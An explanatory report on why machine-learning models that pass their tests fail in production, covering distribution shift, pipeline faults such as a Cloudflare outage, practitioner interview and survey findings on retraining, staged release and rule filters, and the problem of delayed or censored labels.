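# Why machine-learning systems are hard to keep robust in production, and what interviews with practitioners show about the gap with research

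## What makes a model that passed its tests fail in production?

Machine-learning programs, which engineers call models, take their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to flag fraudulent payments, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and online shops to recommend products. A model is in production once it has been released and serves real users or makes real decisions. The practitioners who build, run or secure these systems include machine-learning engineers, data scientists and security analysts. Many of them have seen a model do well before release and badly after it. Researchers have published many methods for preventing this, but practitioners say in interviews that they use few of them.

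Engineers train a model on past cases, each with an input x (the details of a payment, say) and a correct answer y (fraud or not), called the ground-truth label. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely match the labels. A model could achieve this by simply storing the cases, so engineers set some aside before training and score the model on those, which is called held-out testing. If the model is right on 96% of the held-out cases, the team expects it to be right on about 96% of new ones.

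That expectation depends on new cases resembling old ones. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, put the point in terms of risk, meaning the average penalty for wrong predictions. A team can compute the empirical risk, which is the average over the n cases it has:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model and L is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the answer is y. The team wants to know the true risk, which is the expected penalty over the distribution that live cases come from. If the n test cases are independent draws from that same distribution, the empirical risk, which is the average penalty on the test cases, approaches the true risk as n grows. If they are draws from some other distribution, the empirical risk approaches the expected penalty on that distribution instead, so a bigger test set does not help.

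Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so they share its peculiarities. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It had samples from sick patients and got its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they also differed in age, hormone levels and physical activity. It would have done well on held-out samples from the same groups but not on the patients the test was meant for, and the startup wasted a lot of money.

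Time has a similar effect, but more slowly. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that a model with high accuracy on held-out data from the same period as its training data may fail on later inputs. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model whose training stopped in January 2012 with one that received new data every month, and the gap between them widens over the years. Testing on data from a later period than the training data is an obvious improvement, but good results on last month's data still don't guarantee good results on next month's. Distribution shift is the general term for any difference between the statistical patterns of the training data and the production data.

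### The system around the model

A model in production is one step in a pipeline. Code turns source data, such as transaction records or web requests, into features, the individual values that the model takes as input. The model turns the features into a score, and a decision rule turns the score into an action, such as "block the payment if the score is above 0.9". The outcome of that action may or may not reveal the right answer.

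MLOps (machine learning operations) is the practices and tools that teams use to deploy, monitor and maintain models. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) describes it as an extension of DevOps, the established way of releasing ordinary software in short, automated cycles. The machine-learning cycle runs from collecting and cleaning data through training, testing, deployment and monitoring, then back to training on newer data. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) covers 150 academic and 48 industry sources and found that they use the term loosely. Some treated MLOps as the job of moving models from the laboratory into production, some as DevOps with models added, and some as careful record-keeping for experiments.

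A model that passed its tests can fail in production because the mix of inputs changes, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the data pipeline breaks, or somebody attacks the model. Only the first two are distribution shift in the ordinary sense, and most of the theory is about them.

### Pipeline faults

A pipeline fault is an error in the code or infrastructure that carries data to the model or passes its scores on. Eken and colleagues give the example of software that feeds metric measurements to a model built on imperial ones. A length in centimetres is still a valid number, so nothing crashes, but the predictions are wrong. Practitioners call a wrong output with no crash, error message or warning a silent failure.

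An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, caused both visible crashes and silent errors. Cloudflare runs a model that gives every request a bot score, and its customers write rules that use the score to decide which bots to let in. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends a file listing the model's features to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 on 18 November 2025. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the file grew past a limit of 200. The newer version of the traffic software crashed and served error pages, while the older version kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing. Those with rules against bots would have blocked large numbers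 of genuine visitors.

Neither the traffic nor the model had changed in any way that mattered, but the engineers at first suspected an attack. The database was partway through a gradual update, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. It took until 14:30 to get core traffic flowing. This is one company's account of a single incident, but it is unusually detailed, and it suggests that causes that seem separate in theory can be hard to tell apart while the system is down.

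### When the data change

For the first two causes some notation helps. Write P(x) for how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) for how likely each answer is once the input is given. Together they fix the distribution of cases:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x)

Data drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of inputs. Concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given those inputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* gives hospital examples of both. Data drift happens slowly when falling smoking rates change the mix of patients arriving at an emergency department, and quickly when a new disease changes it. Concept drift happens when the hospital changes its procedures so that patients who look just like earlier patients now have different outcomes.

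A model's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the model and its accuracy on each type of case stay the same. Suppose a model is right on 98% of cases from a company's established customers and 80% of cases from new customers. At release, new customers make up 10% of cases, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. If a promotion then raises their share to 40%, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%, and errors rise from 38 to 92 per thousand cases.

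The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change while the mix stays at 10%. Established customers send the same kinds of input as before, but some of those inputs now have a different correct answer. Accuracy in that group falls from 98% to 92%, which again brings overall accuracy to 90.8%.

| Situation | New customers' share | Accuracy, established | Accuracy, new | Overall accuracy |
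|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 98% | 80% | 96.2% |
| Data drift | 40% | 98% | 80% | 90.8% |
| Concept drift | 10% | 92% | 80% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 40% | 92% | 80% | 87.2% |

The two middle rows show the same accuracy but need different repairs. After the data drift, the old examples are still correct, and the team mainly needs more examples of new customers. After the concept drift, some of the old examples are misleading. The data drift is also easier to notice, because a count of customers by type reveals it at once but doesn't reveal the concept drift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. A drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alert when live data differ from reference data,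 would also miss this change if it checked only the inputs.

Data drift can also be harmless. If the model had been right on 98% of both groups, no change in the mix would have mattered. It is also hard to guess which events will shift the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no detectable shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a heart test, but did find one when another hospital changed how often it ran certain blood tests. Models also carried over from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction.

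P(y), the overall frequency of each answer, can also change. If each answer still produces the same kinds of input, statisticians call this label shift. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The categories overlap, because by Bayes' rule such a change will usually alter P(x) and P(y|x) too. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud models using F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of frauds caught. F1 fell by 24% to 30% between the earliest and latest test windows, and the steepest drop came as the fraud rate went from 3.49% to 3.13%. That change in the fraud rate could lower F1 by about a tenth at most, so something else was probably changing as well.

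Real episodes tend to combine several kinds of shift. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic changed both how often codes appeared and how they related to one another. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* adds that data collection and clinical decisions changed in the same period as the mix of patients. Shifts also differ in pace. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, gradual drift in which old and new patterns coexist for a while, incremental drift in small steps, and recurrent drift in which an old pattern returns, such as a shop's Christmas trade. Papers define the terms differently. *CaDrift* counts a change in the input distribution P(x) alone as a "virtual" form of concept drift, while Tamang and colleagues use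 "concept shift" for the arrival of classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model that sorts dogs from cats.

Releasing a model sometimes changes the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing loan decisions on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

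### Attacks, and two meanings of robustness

Those applicants are already close to attacking the model. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, reveal information or be copied. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. During training, an attacker can tamper with the data or the model, which is called poisoning. After deployment, an attacker can alter an input, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. This is called an adversarial example, and a well-known case is a stop sign altered so that a vision model reads it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also query a deployed model to extract facts about its training data or inner workings.

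Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will hold up in production. In the example above, the model is wrong on only 2% of established customers' cases. That error rate may be tolerable under ordinary drift, but an attacker who finds out which cases the model gets wrong can send only those.

Researchers and practitioners both call protection against such failures robustness, but they often mean different things by it. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined", though most of the definitions it collected describe something a researcher can measure on a model. For natural robustness, the researcher adds common corruptions to the inputs, such as noise in a photo taken in poor light, and records how far performance drops. For adversarial robustness, the researcher picks a distance measure and a limit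 ε, and checks whether the prediction stays the same, f(x′) = f(x), for every altered input x′ within ε of the original x. Formal robust training tries to improve the result.

An engineer on call is more likely to use "robustness" to mean that the service keeps working. Bayram and Ahmed quote an international standards report that defines it as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any condition". Their example is a navigation app that keeps giving sensible routes despite accidents, roadworks and missing traffic data. They use "resilience" for recovery from hardware failures and software bugs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, considered treating robustness and security as separate qualities, but kept them together because the practitioners they interviewed saw both as coping with hostile or abnormal conditions.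 Twelve of their 15 interviewees rated robustness 4 or 5 out of 5 for importance. Those ratings are not evidence that practitioners want robustness measured by ε. Measuring how well Cloudflare's model tolerates altered inputs would not have warned anyone about an oversized file. A definition that covers both meanings of robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings differ, by accident or by design, from those it was built on.

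### How researchers study practitioners

Outsiders learn most of what they know about daily practice by asking practitioners. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a prepared list of topics but also pursues whatever the participant raises. In a focus group, several practitioners discuss the topics together and can contradict one another. Wang and colleagues found their 15 interviewees through personal contacts and then referrals, and talked to each for 45 to 70 minutes. Two researchers separately gave each segment of the transcripts short labels, called codes, such as "robustness, challenge". They compared results (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and grouped the segments into themes. *Zeno* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners about how they evaluate models. Its researchers followed a common rule and stopped recruiting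 once the last few conversations yielded no new themes. Samples this small can show that a practice exists and why people say they follow it, but not how common it is, so some teams add a survey. Wang and colleagues turned their findings into statements and asked 50 other practitioners, recruited through a paid online panel, to rate their agreement from 1 to 5.

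## How do engineers keep a deployed model working?

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers about how they keep released models working. Each engineer was responsible for a model that repeatedly makes predictions, in products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and online advertising. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to understand this work so that they could build better tools for it.

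The researchers recruited engineers in rounds during the 2021–2022 academic year. The first round relied on the professors' contacts and skewed towards large companies in the western United States, so the team advertised in online communities and sought out smaller firms. The final 18 engineers were split evenly among small companies (under 100 employees), medium companies and large companies (1,000 or more). Twelve still worked in the western United States, and all had at least five years' experience.

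The interviews were video calls lasting 45 to 75 minutes. They covered how the engineers build, deploy, evaluate and monitor models, and how they deal with bugs. The researchers coded the transcripts using grounded theory, in which the categories come from the transcripts and early analysis shapes later interviews. They arrived at five themes. By the 16th interview the same themes kept coming up, and the last two interviews confirmed them.

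The engineers described a loop of four stages that needs people throughout, although the team had expected software to do most of the work after release. In data preparation, scheduled jobs collect and clean data, and people check the labels. In experimentation, engineers try to improve the model, more often by adding features than by changing the type of model. In evaluation and deployment, they test a change and release it gradually. In monitoring and response, they watch the live system and repair it. The counts below are of engineers who mentioned a practice, and the number who follow it may differ.

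### Retraining on a schedule

A company's data jobs usually run as a chain of tasks, each starting when the tasks it depends on have finished. Several engineers had added retraining to the chain, so that new data automatically produced a new model. One engineer at a cybersecurity company retrained daily because a single daily job was easiest to run and because nobody then had to worry about the model going stale.

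Teams retrained their models as often as every hour or as rarely as every few months, and nobody reported a scientific way of choosing the interval. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". Another's model took three to four hours to train, so the team started each run as soon as the last one finished.

Research offers less help here than one might expect. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that few machine-learning papers tackle the question directly. It argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. A simplified example shows how these interact. Suppose one retraining costs c, and the daily losses from errors grow by a for every day since the last retraining. A team that retrains every T days then has an average daily cost of

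C(T) = c/T + aT/2

The cost is lowest at T = √(2c/a). If a retraining costs $200 and the daily loss grows by $4 each day, the best interval is 10 days, at an average cost of $40 a day. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days costs $50 a day, and retraining daily costs $202. A guess within a factor of two of the best interval therefore raises the cost by at most 25%, so a rough guess may be good enough.

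A team that has never measured how fast its model gets worse can't know how close its guess is. Frequent retraining also hides the decline, because no model stays live long enough to show it. A team could measure the decline by keeping an old version and scoring it on new cases, although in many applications the labels for those cases arrive late.

Logs are a useful check on what engineers remember. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed four months of records from 3,000 pipelines at Google, which had trained more than 450,000 models. Pipelines retrained their models seven times a day on average, but only about one retraining in four led to a deployment. Some new models were no better than the current one or failed a check, and others were held back because the system limited how often it released updates. Treating each new model as a candidate in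 this way is much safer than releasing every one automatically, since a model trained on corrupted data will make bad predictions until somebody replaces it.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the interview study, separates "natural" drift, the slow change that engineers expect, from "unnatural" drift, in which data go missing or arrive corrupted. Seven engineers said that frequent retraining took care of natural drift, and one of them couldn't think of a time it had caused trouble. They worried more about unnatural drift, much of which comes under the pipeline faults described in the previous section. Retraining doesn't fix these faults, and it may train the new model on the corrupted or incomplete data.

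Retraining also doesn't update the hand-built parts of a pipeline. One engineer's team had turned a continuous number into categories, with boundaries chosen from old data. As the data changed, the boundaries became useless and the predictions went wrong. Another team had to keep updating the code that prepared text for its language models because the common words changed.

Retraining seems a sound answer to slow change when correct, recent labels are available. The engineers' lack of worry is weaker evidence that slow change is harmless, because one of the seven also said that feedback came at least two weeks late and that they had no idea how well their models did on live data.

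### Testing before and during release

Engineers judge a new model on held-out cases, called a validation set. This set usually stays fixed in textbooks, but ten of the engineers described adding to it whenever the live model failed. At one small language-technology company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more cases like the failures and added them to the validation set. An engineer at a bank instead sorted cases by type of error before release and built a separate validation set for each group on which the model did badly. Companies with higher stakes, such as makers of self-driving cars, had whole teams for this work.

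Adding live failures to the validation set is one of the better habits in the study, because each failure that somebody notices becomes a test for every later model. The set still lacks failures that nobody notices, and scores become harder to compare over time. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 validation cases, and the team adds 100 live cases that it got wrong. Its score falls from 95% to 86.4% although the model hasn't changed. To compare an old model with a new one, the team has to run both on the current set.

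Ten engineers described using staged deployment because even a good validation set leaves a lot of doubt. They release a change to a small share of users or machines first, then widen the release after checks. Companies had between one and four stages, under various names. A sandbox sometimes came first, and at one company staff used it to pose as customers and try to make a chatbot swear. In a shadow stage, the new model makes predictions on live inputs alongside the current one, without showing them to users. The change then goes to perhaps 1% of traffic, then to larger shares, and finally to everyone. Although retraining was automatic, engineers looked at the results themselves and decided whether to move a model to the next stage.

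Staged deployment limits the damage from a bad model, but it can't catch every fault. Shankar and colleagues point out in the 2022 version that a shadow stage can't properly test a recommender system, because users can't click on the hidden recommendations. Staged deployment can also miss rare faults. For example, a stage that handles 10,000 requests will probably not reveal a fault that affects one request in 50,000.

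Trying new ideas is also slow. An engineer in advertising said that trying a new feature took more than three months. In that time, users' behaviour could change and turn a good idea into a bad one. Around 40% to 50% of ideas reached an initial launch, and the company later dropped about half of those, so about 20% to 25% of all ideas survived.

Teams usually judged success at each stage by a product metric, a measure the business cares about, such as how many users click or cancel. They agreed on the metric with product managers or customers before the first release. At a company that makes website-building software, a change went fully live only if it led to a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. The engineer at the bank thought many projects fail because teams never tie the model's performance to such a metric.

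Judging a model by the company's metrics stops teams from shipping accuracy gains that help nobody. But a metric may change for reasons unrelated to the model. One engineer had to abandon an experiment that was going well because the company switched metrics halfway through. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A cloud-computing company had fixed rules to reserve resources for critical customers, including hospitals at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and it sometimes held back changes that would have improved the average.

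### When the live model goes wrong

Six engineers described on-call rotations, in which one person takes responsibility for a model for a week or two. The on-call engineer opens a ticket for each problem and writes up the major ones at the end of the shift. On-call engineers spend a lot of their time on alerts that turn out not to matter. Some teams also set a service-level objective, a minimum standard such as 95% accuracy, and treat the pipeline as broken when it falls below that.

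Finding the cause of a fault can take a long time, so engineers try to restore service first. Five engineers kept fallback models, older or simpler versions they could switch to at once. Six ran a separate model for each customer, so that a fault affecting one customer would not affect the others. A fallback helps only if somebody notices the failure and the fallback doesn't fail the same way. In the Cloudflare outage described in the previous section, an older model reading the same oversized feature file would probably have failed too.

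When a model makes a specific mistake, engineers often write a rule to correct it. An engineer at the small language-technology company had a model that picked out names in text. It kept getting the name of Egypt's president wrong because the name has many spellings (Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's surname also appears in English as Sissi and al-Sisi, for example). To correct this in the model itself, the team would have had to relabel all the training data, train a new model and replace the old one. The engineer instead added a rule that compares strings of letters and treats a close enough match as the president's name.

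For this mistake, the rule was clearly a better choice than retraining. It took little work, could go live quickly, and the engineer could read it and see what it would do. It also left predictions about other names unchanged, which retraining might not have done. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this risk as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns its features together, so changing one input or setting can alter how it uses all the rest.

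Rules also help when the model lacks the information to answer. A financial-technology company had a chatbot that suggested replies to customers. If someone asked when the business opened, the model might answer "9 am" with no information about opening hours, so the engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. They found many such cases by testing in a sandbox and watching the early stages of release, and ended up with a lot of filters.

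### Why the rules accumulate

Each rule is easy to add but risky to remove. A recommender-systems engineer said that filters stayed in place even after the models improved, because removing one might cause unforeseen failures. The person who wrote the rule may also have left the company. Over time the pipeline becomes a mixture of models, filters and special cases. Engineers call this a "pipeline jungle", a phrase Sculley and colleagues had used more narrowly for tangled data preparation. One engineer said that making a single change meant considering its effects on one system after another.

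Sculley and colleagues at Google describe this as technical debt, a term the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that working quickly now creates later. They think there are often good reasons to take on debt, but they worry that machine-learning systems build it up in places where engineers can't find it by reading the code.

A correction applied on top of a model can cause errors when the model changes. Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and an engineer subtracts ten minutes from every prediction. If somebody later retrains the model and removes the error, the system will underestimate by ten minutes, so its predictions will be no better even though the model has improved. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem for corrections that are themselves learned models. When several are stacked on each other, improving any one of them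 can make the whole system worse.

Regular retraining can also make a fixed threshold wrong. Suppose a bank blocks payments that score above 0.9, and the retrained model gives somewhat higher scores to everything. The bank will block more payments even if fraud hasn't increased. Sculley and colleagues suggest using held-out data to choose the threshold automatically each time the model changes.

Engineers also can't test every combination of rules, because ten rules that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Sculley and colleagues make a similar point about old experimental code left inside production systems. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They recommend reviewing this code periodically and deleting what nobody uses. In bad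 cases, they would scrap the pipeline and redesign it, which takes more work at first but can make later changes much easier.

The paper draws on experience at one company and doesn't measure how much harm technical debt causes. But engineers interviewed years later, mostly at other firms, described the same problem, and most of the pipelines they discussed had become "pipeline jungles".

Sculley and colleagues also list processes with many manual steps as a warning sign, but whether a manual step is a problem depends on the step. Updating dozens of thresholds by hand after every retraining is repetitive work in which people will make mistakes. Engineers who approve every release by hand are judging a new and uncertain change, and a person may well be the right one to do that.

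### Why a fixed list of tests isn't enough

In ordinary software, engineers can write tests for most of the ways a program is likely to fail. Shankar and colleagues concluded that this approach works less well for machine learning because the bugs follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds of bug recur and a very large number of others occur only once each.

Several engineers had run into data leakage, in which a model trains on information that won't be available when it makes live predictions, and several had accidentally swapped the labels in a classifier. But most of the bugs they described were unlike anyone else's. One had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text. Another found that the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted. A third had a feature in which half the entries had been missing for a long time.

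A hypothetical example shows why a fixed list of tests misses many failures when most come from rare bugs. Suppose ten common kinds of bug cause 30% of failures, and 700 rare kinds cause 0.1% each. Ten tests, one for each common kind, would catch 30% of failures. Another 70 tests for rare kinds would catch only 7% more, and only if engineers had anticipated those 70 kinds. The study didn't count bugs, so the real distribution is unknown. Engineers may also be more likely to tell an interviewer about strange bugs than dull ones.

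The symptoms varied less than the causes. Often a model did well before release and much worse immediately after. To narrow down the cause, engineers compared results across customer groups or types of input. Some faults leave hardly any symptom. In one case, a change to the training code mistakenly swapped two variables, but training accuracy was still high. A colleague caught this while reading the code, and the engineer who described the case didn't think anything else would have revealed it.

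General checks, such as comparing accuracy across groups of customers, are probably a better use of engineers' time than adding more and more specific tests. Specific tests are still worth writing for bugs that have already happened, and a growing validation set provides them.

### Velocity, visibility and versioning

Shankar and colleagues organise their interview findings around three qualities. Velocity is how quickly a team can go from an idea to a trained model, or from a bug to a repair. Visibility is how well everyone involved can see what the pipeline is doing. Versioning is keeping track of successive versions of data, code, models and rules. The three often reinforce one another. A team that can see where a fault lies will fix it sooner, and one that has kept last week's model can go back to it within minutes.

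Working quickly can conflict with keeping track of the work. Engineers who run many experiments at once produce more versions than they can keep track of, and several had become more productive by following one idea at a time. Documentation makes a pipeline easier to understand but takes time, and one engineer said the team learned faster than it could document. Quick repairs add to this work, because engineers must record and maintain every rule they add in a hurry.

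The 2022 version lists validation instead of visibility as the third quality. Validation means testing changes as early as possible, before errors reach users. It, too, conflicts with velocity. At a retail company, every engineer had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, which let them work quickly but caused confusion about whether a model was good enough to release. A self-driving car company made everyone use the same evaluation process and accepted slower releases.

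Both versions rest on the same 18 interviews, so the choice of three qualities partly reflects how the researchers interpreted those interviews. The three qualities are useful for describing the trade-offs, but the study didn't compare successful teams with unsuccessful ones, so it can't show that these qualities make a deployment succeed.

### Do other teams work this way?

The 18 engineers were probably better equipped than most. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski et al., 2024) reports on 188 complete survey responses from 25 countries, collected in early 2022, at about the time of the interviews. Many live models had no monitoring at all, and most respondents had no automated pipeline to retrain and redeploy their models, so teams like these had yet to face the question of how often to retrain.

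Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and their results also agree with the interviews. Respondents named retraining as a remedy for both drift and falling performance, and also mentioned rolling back to an earlier version. Automated monitoring was the most common approach, at 47%, while 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on feedback from users. Experienced practitioners were no more likely to automate than beginners. About 39% needed three days or more to find and fix a problem, which helps explain why engineers want a rule or a fallback they can use immediately.

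*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. It suggests that software now does most of the detecting and reporting of problems, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and response. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live production.

These later studies support the accounts of retraining, rollback and manual work. They provide much less evidence on growing validation sets or accumulated rules. Evidence for those still comes mainly from the interviews and, for the rules, from the earlier Google account.

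### Which habits solve the problem?

One way to judge a maintenance practice is by whether it teaches the team more about its model. Staged deployment and growing validation sets do this, because each release or failure yields evidence the team can use on the next model. Retraining does too if the team compares the new model with the old one on recent, correctly labelled cases. Without that comparison, the team may understand the new model as poorly as the old one.

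Fallbacks and rules mostly keep a system working until engineers can improve the model. That is often worth doing, and for something like the opening-hours filter a rule may be the permanent answer, since the model can't learn from past conversations when a particular shop opens. The Egypt rule is different, because a better model could learn the name. The rule also makes the model's weakness easy to forget, since the system as a whole now gets the name right.

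The engineers already had the means to keep such a rule from becoming permanent. They could add the misread sentences to the validation set and score each new model on them with the rule switched off. Once a model passed, they could run the pipeline without the rule in a shadow stage, check every prediction that changed, and delete the rule if no change was harmful.

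## Why can teams not tell how accurate a live model is?

Before release, a team can score its model on held-out cases with known labels. After release, the labels for new cases often arrive late, and some never arrive, so the team can see what the model predicts but not how often the predictions are right.

### Labels that arrive late

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its ground-truth label. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain why this delay is common in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it. A subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults.

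In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine. Banks also have to check and approve any new model before it goes live. With both delays, the time from first suspecting a problem to confirming it can exceed six months.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a day, its accuracy falls overnight from 95% to 90%, and labels take 14 days to arrive. One of the 18 engineers in the previous section reported a delay of at least two weeks. Errors rise from 500 a day to 1,000, so the model makes 7,000 extra errors before the first label from after the fall arrives. A single day's labels would then be enough to reveal the fall. Almost all the extra errors happen during the wait for labels, so a better statistical test on those labels would hardly reduce the total.

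Delay also makes recent data misleading. A payment that nobody has disputed yet may be genuine, or it may be fraud that the cardholder hasn't noticed. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends leaving out roughly the last 60 days of payments when training a model. A team training a model at the end of December would use payments only up to the end of October, so the newest data would be two months old on the day of release.

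### Outcomes that the system itself hides

Some labels never arrive because acting on the prediction prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a lender refuses an application, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can find its mistakes only among the applications it approved. Similarly, if a bank blocks a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute. Statisticians call such outcomes censored.

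The cases that do have labels are also unrepresentative. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Monedo counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the usual way.

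A model tested only on approved loans is therefore tested on easier cases than it will face in use. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues evaluated a model on past approvals and estimated that about 1.4% of the applicants it rated safest would default. When they evaluated it on a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%.

Censoring can also undermine retraining, the engineers' usual fix for drift. In Manapat's account, a team trains a fraud model, blocks every payment that scores above 50, and a year later trains a new model in the same way on newer data. The new model does much worse. Fraudsters may have adapted, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocking, which removed the outcomes of high-scoring payments from the newer data.

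### How teams notice trouble without labels

For *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues surveyed 30 people with experience of machine-learning systems, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. They recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and referrals. Each respondent chose up to five problems they had met with models in production. Nineteen people chose silent failure, more than any other problem. Seventeen chose data unlike the training data, 17 chose a lack of transparency, and only nine chose adversarial attacks.

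The survey also asked how respondents find out that a model isn't working properly. The most common answer was user feedback, with 19 mentions. Monitoring tools had 16 and system crashes had seven. The gap of three between user feedback and monitoring tools means little, because this is a small convenience sample and three of the 30 respondents had never deployed a model. Still, the answers suggest that many teams depend on somebody outside the team to notice errors.

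Teams can learn from user complaints that something is wrong, but they can't calculate an error rate from them. Users don't see every error or report every one they see. A customer will probably complain if a bank blocks a genuine payment, but a fraudster won't report a payment that should have been blocked. Someone refused a loan may also complain, but can't prove that they would have repaid it.

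Abdelkader and colleagues propose ML-On-Rails, a software wrapper around the model that would make some silent failures visible. It checks that inputs are valid, for instance that an image has the right dimensions. It flags inputs that look unlike the training data, using a threshold on the model's highest score for any answer, and uses a second model to check for adversarial attacks. If it finds no problem, it returns the prediction, an explanation of which features influenced it, and the web status code 200, which means success. For an invalid input or a suspected attack, it returns the error code 500.

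The researchers first asked respondents which of these safeguards mattered in a wrapper of this kind, then showed them an example of ML-On-Rails and asked how effective its safeguards were. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Safeguard | Important in a wrapper | Effective in ML-On-Rails |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 43% | 70% |
| Detecting drift or unfamiliar data | 83% | 80% |
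| Detecting attacks | 77% | 67% |
| Explanations | 80% | 80% |
| Error codes | 80% | 50% |

Seeing the example seems to have persuaded people to support input validation. The drop in support for error codes is harder to interpret because the two questions differ. Respondents' comments suggest that some wanted error codes but disliked the ones in the example. Some objected that one general message covered several different faults. Others warned that telling a sender about a detected attack would help attackers work out the defence, and suggested sending a vague reply and keeping the details in an internal log.

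Respondents judged the wrapper from an example, so the survey can't show whether it would reduce silent failures in a live system. Some failures would certainly get past it, because the wrapper returns code 200 when an input looks ordinary and the model gives a wrong answer a high score.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have tried to estimate live accuracy from inputs that have no labels yet, usually starting with a reference set of older cases whose labels the team knows. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods and introduces a new one.

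Importance weighting counts a reference case more heavily if cases like it have become more common. Let rᵢ be 1 if the model was right on reference case i and 0 if it was wrong. The estimate from n reference cases is

A_live ≈ (1/n) × [w(x₁)r₁ + … + w(xₙ)rₙ], where w(x) = P_live(x) / P_ref(x)

In the earlier example, the model is right on 98% of cases from established customers and 80% from new ones. The reference set has 900 established customers, with 882 correct predictions, and 100 new ones, with 80 correct. New customers' share then rises from 10% to 40%, so each new customer gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each established one a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The estimate is (882 × 2/3 + 80 × 4)/1,000 = 90.8%, which equals the model's true accuracy on the new mix of customers.

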